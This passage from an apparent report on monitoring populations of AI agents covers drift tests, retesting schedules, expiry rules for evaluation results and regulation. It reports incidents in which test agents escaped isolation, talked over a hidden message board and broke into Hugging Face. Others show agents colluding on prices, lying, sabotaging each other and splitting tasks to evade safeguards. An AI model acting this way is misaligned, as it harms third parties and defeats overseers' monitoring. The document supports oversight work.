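Helm and colleagues also conjecture that no monitor of any kind can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every harmful drift. Nobody has proved this. They expect it to hold even for monitors that can read agents' reasoning or memory writes, but they call that an open question.

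The trade-off is less troubling when an operator knows which outcome it wants to prevent. A limit of hoarding on 2% of days, for example, doesn't move with the market, and agents are free to learn new behavior as long as they stay below it. The 2021 paper takes this approach to predictive models by tracking how much harm their errors do instead of looking for any change. *WATCH* (2025) aims to adapt to mild changes in a model's inputs and raise alarms at harmful ones. Both methods were designed for models whose predictions someone can eventually check. In a market, people first have to agree on what counts as hoarding, and agents may cause harm that the definition misses. It seems sensible to use fixed limits for known harms and a control chart for unexpected changes.

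### Has anything changed since the test?

An operator may only want to know whether today's agents still behave like the ones it tested. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) uses the same kind of map to test for change between two dates. For a single agent, the test measures how far the agent has moved between the dates. It then pools and shuffles the answers from both dates and measures the distance again, many times. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. For a group, the test randomly swaps the two dates for some agents and checks whether the group's real overall shift stands out from the shifts measured after swapping.

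The researchers applied it to 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. All ran on the same small model, and each could retrieve its politician's Twitter posts up to a given date. At each of 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, every agent answered 300 questions 25 times each, with 100 questions each on public health, general politics, and sweets and chocolate. The largest shifts on public health clustered around the first two years of COVID-19. This clustering was weaker and not statistically significant for general politics, and absent for sweets.

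The choice of questions matters a great deal, because an operator who had asked only about chocolate would have missed the effect of the pandemic. Bridgeford and Helm say that no principled way yet exists to decide when a set of questions is broad enough. For the booking market, the questions should at least cover fully booked Fridays and cancelled reservations.

In simulations, the test for single agents wrongly reported a change in 5% to 10% of cases where nothing had changed. Applied to 40 unchanged booking agents, it would flag two to four of them on average. The group test's false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5%, and it needs far less computation, so it is the better choice for a population.

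Neither test identifies the cause of a change or shows whether it is harmful. The congressional agents also answered questions in isolation, without talking to each other. Booking agents may give the same answers as at launch even though hoarding has risen because twice as many of them now compete for the tables. Detecting a change is a good reason to rerun the simulation, but detecting none doesn't prove that the old result still holds.

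### The price of delay

Suppose agents handle a million interactions a day and their failure rate rises from 1 to 5 in 100,000. Failures rise from 10 to 50 a day. If the operator takes three days to react, there will be 120 additional failures.

An operator who recognises every failure would notice within a day, because chance would almost never turn an average of 10 into 50. But many operators can afford to check only a sample. If this one checks a random 1% of interactions, it finds on average one failure every ten days before the rise and one every two days afterwards. With an alarm at five failures in a fortnight, it has about an 83% chance of noticing within two weeks of the rise, by which time there have been 560 additional failures. (If nothing had changed, about 1.4% of fortnights would trigger a false alarm.)

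People can delay the response to a problem more than statistics do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June. Responders found that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

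The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day, 23 days after the first alert. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the people leading the response in July didn't see why this mattered. This information didn't reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the test.

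These tests ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products, so the delays don't show how well the company monitors its customers' agents. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew the details of the incident when it made this claim.

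In the example with a million interactions, a response within an hour would limit the damage to about two more failures if the monitor detected the problem at once. But agents can do a lot in a few hours. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry into the incident by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. More than 50 agents were posting on the message board within a few hours of the first message. When one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours. Eventually about 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 joined the attack.

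### Who can see what

Live monitoring observes the real population, but *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that deployers can monitor only the agents they control, and that everyone else's agents are black boxes to them.

An insurer that runs all its own agents can record every message, tool call and memory. An operator with 10 of a market's 40 booking agents sees much less. If agents deal with each other in random pairs, the operator's agents take part in 44% of the interactions, but it has both sides' records for only 6%.

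The platform that runs the booking market can see every reservation and cancellation, so it can notice that eight agents are each holding five tables. Each agent's record looks unremarkable on its own, but together the agents hold all 40 tables. The same paper argues that a monitor sometimes has to combine several agents' records because no single record reveals the harm. However, the platform can't see the agents' private instructions and memories, so it may detect hoarding without knowing why it is happening.

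An open network may have no platform standing between the participants, so Reid and colleagues write that monitoring by a platform doesn't carry over to such environments. Organisations could voluntarily pool their observations, or use statistics to infer what is happening across the network from the part they can see, but these methods are at an early stage and no one has settled who would run them.

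Neither Hugging Face's nor OpenAI's monitoring was enough by itself to explain the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company's automated monitoring had detected the intrusion. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that a swarm of AI agents was responsible, but not which model they used. OpenAI had the agents' own records but at first didn't connect them with the intrusion. The companies found the link on 20 July, when they compared stolen login credentials.

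### What live cases revealed

Anderson reviews this incident and two others in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In one, agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute. In the other, a hacking group divided its work among several Claude agents, so that no single task looked harmful enough to trigger the safeguards. Anderson concludes that a group may lack safety properties that each of its members has, and that many methods for monitoring single agents won't work for groups.

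Two of these three incidents happened during tests of what agents could do. The designers meant the runs to be independent and had not set out to measure coordination between them. It came to light through records and alerts. Anderson writes that tests of single agents might have revealed the same willingness to cheat, but not how a swarm would develop. Developers still publish few results on groups of agents. In the reports that accompany new models, Anderson found only one regular multi-agent test, a business simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, and some basic ones for Claude Opus 5.

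Anderson also warns that when one copy of a model misbehaves in some situation, other copies are likely to do the same. If the monitor is a language model, it may have the same fault. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring with a different model, ideally one from a different family.

Live observation can also supply ideas for tests. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language, without being told about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.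 A live case had shown that such conflicts occur, but measuring how often and comparing models required a controlled test.

Another of Anthropic's experiments shows why a monitor should look at outcomes as well as messages. Between three and eight agents set prices in a simulated market. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without any direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings, and a monitor that only searched messages for agreements would have found nothing.

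Anthropic expects that unless people deliberately study the conditions for safe interaction beforehand, they will discover them in production. Monitoring makes it more likely that someone will notice these conditions, but by then the agents are already dealing with real customers.

### How early a warning can come

Early observations are sometimes very informative. In the song experiment, Hashemi and colleagues found that runaway cascades among agents were less able to correct themselves than those among people, so an early lead may well last. Monitoring has an advantage over testing here because it can show which way the real population is going, while repeated simulations can show only how widely outcomes vary. But by the time an early lead is visible, later agents are already following it, so the outcome may be hard to change. The outcomes of the simulated towns also seemed predictable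 after a week, but nobody had made that prediction in advance.

In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and Wu (2026) looked for warning signs such as loops and unreliable tools in teams of three agents. In failed runs that triggered a warning, an average of 58.1% of the tokens were used after the first warning. In a pilot with ten tasks, the team responded to warnings by changing its search or demanding more evidence, which reduced the share of tokens used after a warning from 64% to 30%. These figures show that there was often time to act on a warning, but not how many failures came without one or how many warnings were false.

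New systems can be especially hard to monitor. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran an early-stage auditing system 220 times, on documents with planted errors and on clean ones. The monitors could not distinguish the two kinds of run, because faults in the connections between the system's parts hid the difference. Monitors that examined one run at a time found many minor defects, while those that compared runs found fewer but more serious ones. If a booking market has similar faults at launch, data from its first weeks may be a poor baseline, even though the operator needs that data to check whether the original test was right.

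For populations, *Beyond Component Testing* recommends tracking events between agents, such as lost messages, conflicting instructions and handovers that take too long. These events might reveal a change in joint behaviour before any single agent looks unusual. The paper leaves open which monitors can do this early enough to prevent harm.

### Harms that cannot wait for an alarm

Whether monitoring is enough depends on how much harm agents can do before someone stops them, and whether anyone can undo it. If agents hoard Friday's restaurant tables on Monday, the platform can still release the tables. If they do it an hour before dinner, the restaurant loses the evening's income, but the operator can compensate it. If they leak a medical record, nobody can make it private again.

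Some failures also happen too fast for people to respond. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents competed for places in a job queue with limited capacity and began to send requests automatically, 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. At 30 requests a second, a single program sends 108,000 in the hour that OpenAI's new procedure allows for a response. A fixed limit on requests would stop it immediately, without anyone having to interpret an alarm.

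Operators can also delay an action so that monitoring has time to work. If a booking for more than three tables took effect only after an hour, staff could cancel it before any customer lost a table. A monitor that checks an agent's retrieved memories before the agent responds also acts before the harm occurs. Both methods depend on recognising the problem from a single case, because there is no time to wait for the rate of such cases to rise.

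When a harm is rare and irreversible, the operator can't wait to count incidents. If an agent could leak a customer's medical records, the operator should test for that before launch and deny the agent access to any records it doesn't need. Monitoring can then check that the access limits still work, for instance by raising an alarm when an agent tries to open a forbidden record.

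## When should a result expire, and who must test again?

It is safer to write down, when a test is finished, what will end the result's validity. Suppose that monitoring shows no unusual harm in the booking market, but a third of the agents now run on models that the test did not include. An operator that has waited until then to decide whether the old result still counts will be tempted to say yes, because a new test costs money and the agents are bringing in revenue.

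### An expiry date, a list of changes or a drift bound

With a fixed expiry date, the operator has to test again after, say, 90 days, whatever has happened. A fixed schedule also catches unannounced changes, but sometimes only weeks after they happen, and some retests will find no change.

To see how these two problems trade off, suppose that changes large enough to make the result stale come at random, once in 20 weeks on average, and that the operator discovers them only by retesting. (This is the rate guessed earlier for Zara, the interviewing agent, from a single unexplained jump.) With $\lambda=1/20$ and an expiry period of $T$ weeks, the share of time during which the operator relies on a stale result is

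$$1-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}.$$

| Expiry period | Time with a stale result | Retests that find no change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 9% | 82% |
| 13 weeks | 26% | 52% |
| 26 weeks | 44% | 27% |

A result can be tied to a list of changes and expire as soon as one of them occurs. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that changes to prompts, models or interfaces can alter behaviour that developers had already accepted. Training can also change how a group of agents behaves. Anderson reports that in the business simulation Vending-Bench Arena, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training that made the model more resistant to hostile agents. It left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. An operator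 that retested with every new version would have seen the behaviour appear and then disappear.

Besides unannounced changes, a list can miss many small ones that add up. It can also omit the transition between versions. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic updated its research agents by running the old and new versions side by side and shifting traffic gradually, to avoid interrupting work in progress. In a market, this creates a mixture of versions that a test of either one alone would not cover. If every update requires a new test, an operator may put off a security fix to avoid testing. The list should therefore let urgent fixes go ahead, with a test soon afterwards.

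Under a drift bound, a result stays valid as long as measurements stay close enough to it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that developers keep a deployed model within a measurable distance of its evaluated state, and that leaving this range automatically trigger a new evaluation. It also wants evaluations to state how long they hold, which it calls a "validity horizon", and suggests that regulators could monitor a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. It does not describe any of its proposals as fully developed.

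The post is about models whose weights change during use and explicitly excludes memory, so applying its proposals to a population with frozen weights is an extension, though a reasonable one. The post also warns that a model that keeps learning might learn from frequent evaluations how to pass them. Similarly, agents with memory could store a monitor's questions unless the monitor uses read-only copies.

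Like any use of live monitoring, a drift bound covers only what the operator measures and usually reacts after harm has begun.

Reid and colleagues suggest two remedies for evaluations that go stale in open environments. The first is to compare an agent with an internal baseline, its own earlier behaviour. The baseline belongs to the operator, so a changing market can't make it out of date, but this comparison would miss harm that comes only from changes around the agent. The second is periodic recalibration, which accounts for those changes because it amounts to running the simulation again. They do not say how often to recalibrate.

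The three rules work best together, with the result ending at whichever limit comes first:

$$t_{\text{end}}=\min(t_{\text{expiry}},\,t_{\text{listed change}},\,t_{\text{drift}}).$$

If a list caught half of the changes in the example above and the operator retested immediately each time, a 13-week expiry period would leave the operator with a stale result at most 15% of the time, down from 26%. A drift bound would reduce this further, depending on how quickly the measurements show a change.

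### A written statement for 200 agents

Suppose a company runs 200 booking agents on a marketplace where 30 companies run 1,000 agents in total. After its population test, the company writes the following statement. All figures and thresholds are illustrative.

| Part of the statement | Content |
|---|---|
| Result | The company's agents hoard 2% of the tables they reserve. It tolerates an error of two percentage points. |
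| Conditions | 1,000 agents with a stated share for each model; up to 2,000 stored bookings per agent; the platform's September rules; runs of 30 days |
| Expiry | 90 days after the test, or 30 days before a provider switches off a tested model, if that is sooner |
| Changes that void the result | A new model, prompt or memory design in the company's own agents; untested models in more than 5% of all agents; an agent with more than 2,000 stored bookings; new booking or cancellation rules; restaurants that start to answer through agents of their own |
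| Monitored every week | Hoarding by the company's agents; cancellations across the marketplace; each model's share; answers to a fixed set of questions |
| Continue | Measured hoarding is below 3.4% and nothing has voided the result. If only the date has passed, the agents may continue for 14 days while the company retests. |
| Restrict | Hoarding is between 3.4% and 4.6%, or a listed change has occurred. Each agent may hold only two tables, and the company adds no agents. |
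| Stop | Hoarding is above 4.6%, or an agent has leaked a customer's private data. |

The second part of the expiry rule gives the company time to compare the old and new populations while it can still run both.

The 5% limit on untested models is a compromise. A limit of 0.34% would keep the overall hoarding rate within the two-point tolerance whatever the newcomers did, but the company would have to retest almost constantly. If 5% of agents are newcomers and agents compete for tables in random groups of six, 26.5% of groups include a newcomer, as calculated earlier. The overall rate then stays within the tolerance only if hoarding in those groups is at most $2/0.265\approx7.5$ points higher than in the test. The company can check this by adding a few plausible newcomers to its simulation.

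Agents reach the memory limit at different times. An agent that makes 20 bookings a day reaches 2,000 after 100 days, when the result has already expired. One that makes 60 a day reaches it after 33 days. The company could keep agents within the limit by storing only the latest 2,000 records for each.

The limits for hoarding allow for measurement error. The company's agents make 28,000 bookings a week, at 20 per agent per day. Bookings by the same agent resemble each other, so suppose they carry as much information as 2,800 independent ones. If the true rate were 4%, the most that the company tolerates, the standard error of the weekly figure would be

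$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04\times0.96}{2{,}800}}\approx0.37\text{ percentage points}.$$

For 95% confidence in one direction, the margin is 1.64 standard errors, or 0.6 points. A measured rate below 3.4% indicates that the true rate is below 4%, and a measured rate above 4.6% indicates that the true rate is above 4%. If the measured rate is between 3.4% and 4.6%, the company can't tell, so it restricts the agents until it knows more.

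Such intermediate steps are useful because an operator that can only continue or stop may hesitate too long. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, describe a "containment ladder" proposed by IBM. It starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down only in critical cases. They also recommend that drift detection run independently of the agents and not rely on their self-reports.

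Stopping the agents can cause harm too. If all 200 released their tables at the same moment, rival agents might rush to reserve them, and customers would lose their bookings. The company should honour existing reservations and block only new ones. Even then, the marketplace would lose a fifth of its agents, which might void the test results of the other 29 companies.

The company also should not restart all 200 agents at once after making repairs. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm, so it might start with 10 agents and then move to 50. A repair may remove only the visible part of a problem. According to Anderson, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI cleared its agents' message board without realising that it existed, and the agents later set it up again.

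### Who is able to act

The company can't enforce all of this alone. For example, it doesn't know which models its rivals use unless the platform makes them declare it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance by the minimum set of rules that binds all the agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as the insurer does with its claims agents, and can retest or shut down the whole population. But an organisation may wrongly believe it is at this level. If a customer starts contacting the insurer through an AI browser, an outside agent has joined the system. A test that assumed human customers no longer covers that system, even though the insurer has changed nothing.

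The marketplace is an example of federated governance, in which several organisations accept common rules, either by agreement or because a platform sets them. No company can test the real population alone, but the shared rules can require joint tests, provide an isolated environment for them, and require companies to report incidents to one another. Reid and colleagues add that joint testing still needs new methods, including a way for independent companies to register their agents and enter them in a shared test.

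In an open environment, no one has authority over every operator. An operator can narrow what its agent is allowed to do, test it against simulated hostile agents, or join others in adopting voluntary standards, but it can't make other operators retest their agents. If a failure spreads across several platforms, no single operator can halt it, and Reid and colleagues note that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

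Bengio and colleagues divide the work by role. Agent developers build the test environments, the organisations that deploy the agents set the release criteria, and outside evaluators check that the agents meet them. Failures that arise between agents fall under "shared responsibilities", which may require several developers to coordinate. This is realistic, but it leaves open who has to start. In the marketplace, the platform is the obvious choice because it sees every booking and can make testing a condition of access.

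### What current rules require

Article 72 of the AI Act is the closest thing in the EU to a legal duty to keep checking AI systems. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. The wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 72* calls for monitoring throughout a system's lifetime, in proportion to the risk.

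For now, this duty has little practical effect. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The postponement does not appear to cover Article 72, which is in a different chapter. But the article's purpose is to check compliance with the postponed requirements, so providers will have hardly anything to check until December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

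Monitoring should, where relevant, include an analysis of how a system interacts with other AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*. This is the closest the Act comes to the idea of a population, and it would give a provider a reason to look at the agents around its own. But each provider answers only for its own system, and Article 72 sets no interval for retesting. The article would probably apply to Zara if employers in the EU used it to select candidates, because employment is one of the listed high-risk areas. Restaurant booking agents are unlikely to count as high-risk.

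A separate EU code of practice covers general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues report that its Commitment 3 commits providers of models with systemic risk to keep assessing and reducing those risks after release. The code applies to model providers, who may know nothing about the markets where agents built on their models interact.

Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI comes closer to addressing the problem. It calls for assurance after deployment that a system works as expected and is unaffected by model drift "or other changes in the environment", which could include new rivals. It also notes that coordination between agents can have unpredictable results. But neither this framework nor the two EU instruments appears to require a population test or say when its results expire.

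### What developers do

Some developers have set retesting intervals for their own models. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both companies have since revised these documents.

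These rules combined a measure of change with a measure of time, much like the marketplace company's statement. But they covered dangerous capabilities of a single model, so neither would require a new assessment when a market's composition changes.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, offer little more, because multi-agent tests were still rare in them when Anderson reviewed them in August 2026. A card published at a model's release also can't describe the population the model will later join. If the card listed the other models in each multi-agent test, readers could tell when those models were no longer typical and better judge the results.

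More testing may happen outside system cards. Bengio and colleagues mention that Amazon Web Services evaluates how agents communicate and hand over tasks, and that Microsoft has tested interactions between agents at scale and found risks that arise only in a network. They add that commercial secrecy makes it harder to test several companies' agents together, so such work tends to stay within one company.

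### Changes approved in advance

US rules for medical devices offer an alternative to starting again after every change. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future modifications together with the device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan should include a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those modifications without a new application as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally requires a new application.

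The marketplace company could do something similar for its own agents. It could test in advance what happens if it moves up to 50 of them to a particular new model, and list that move in the statement as a permitted change. It could also simulate markets in which a rival's model runs from 10% to 40% of the agents. If hoarding stays within the tolerance across that range, a rise in the rival's share from 15% to 30% would not void the result.

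However, the comparison is limited because a manufacturer decides how its device will change, whereas most changes in a market come from other companies. The plan can't include untested models, and the company would have to test every combination of changes it wants to permit, because changes can reinforce one another.

### Who can afford to test again

Frequent retesting can favour large companies. The earlier estimate for comparing two populations of 40 agents was $9,000 to $194,000. If cost grows in proportion to the number of agents, a comparison for this marketplace would cost about $230,000 to $4.9 million. A company with 200 agents might be able to pay that occasionally, but one with ten almost certainly couldn't.

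The smaller company would also struggle with the drift bound. If each agent took bookings at the same rate, its ten agents would provide a twentieth of the data. The standard error at a rate of 4% would be about 1.7 percentage points, so the measured rate would have to be below about 1.3% to show that the true rate is under 4%. Agents that hoard 2% of their tables, as they did in the test, would fail this check in most weeks. The company would need 20 weeks of data to match its larger rival's precision, and the market may have changed again by then.

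The EU's concessions to smaller companies don't solve this. FPF reports that the July amendment extended simplified technical documentation and proportionate quality management to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. These changes reduce paperwork, but they don't make simulations cheaper or provide more data.

The usual reply is that the amount of testing can depend on how much harm is possible. Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation may accept a higher failure rate and fewer controls where the possible harm is minor, but should use more and stronger controls where it is serious. Because a platform can release a hoarded table, a small booking company might reasonably choose a longer expiry period and a wider tolerance. It could also permanently limit its agents to one table per customer, which would prevent most hoarding without any simulation.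 However, its agents would then be less useful on busy nights than those of a larger rival that can afford to test agents with more freedom, so larger companies would keep some of their advantage.

Sharing the test would help more. If each of the 30 companies repeated the simulation whenever a new model passed 5%, they would pay 30 times to learn about the same market. The platform could instead run it once and charge about $230 to $4,900 per agent. The company with ten agents would pay $2,300 to $49,000 and would get a better test, because the other companies could enter their real agents in place of stand-ins. The platform could also pool the monitoring data, which would quickly show whether hoarding had risen across the market, though not whether one small company's agents were responsible.

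The platform also has to decide how to divide the cost of retesting. Charging all of it to the company that introduces a new model would discourage newcomers and protect the companies already there, including any whose agents hoard, even though it sounds fair to charge the company that made everyone else's results out of date.

Scaling effort to the stakes also doesn't help a small company whose agents could cause serious harm. A clinic with three agents needs the same protection for medical records as a hospital chain with 3,000, so it would have to rely even more on tests that a supplier or platform runs for many clinics at once.
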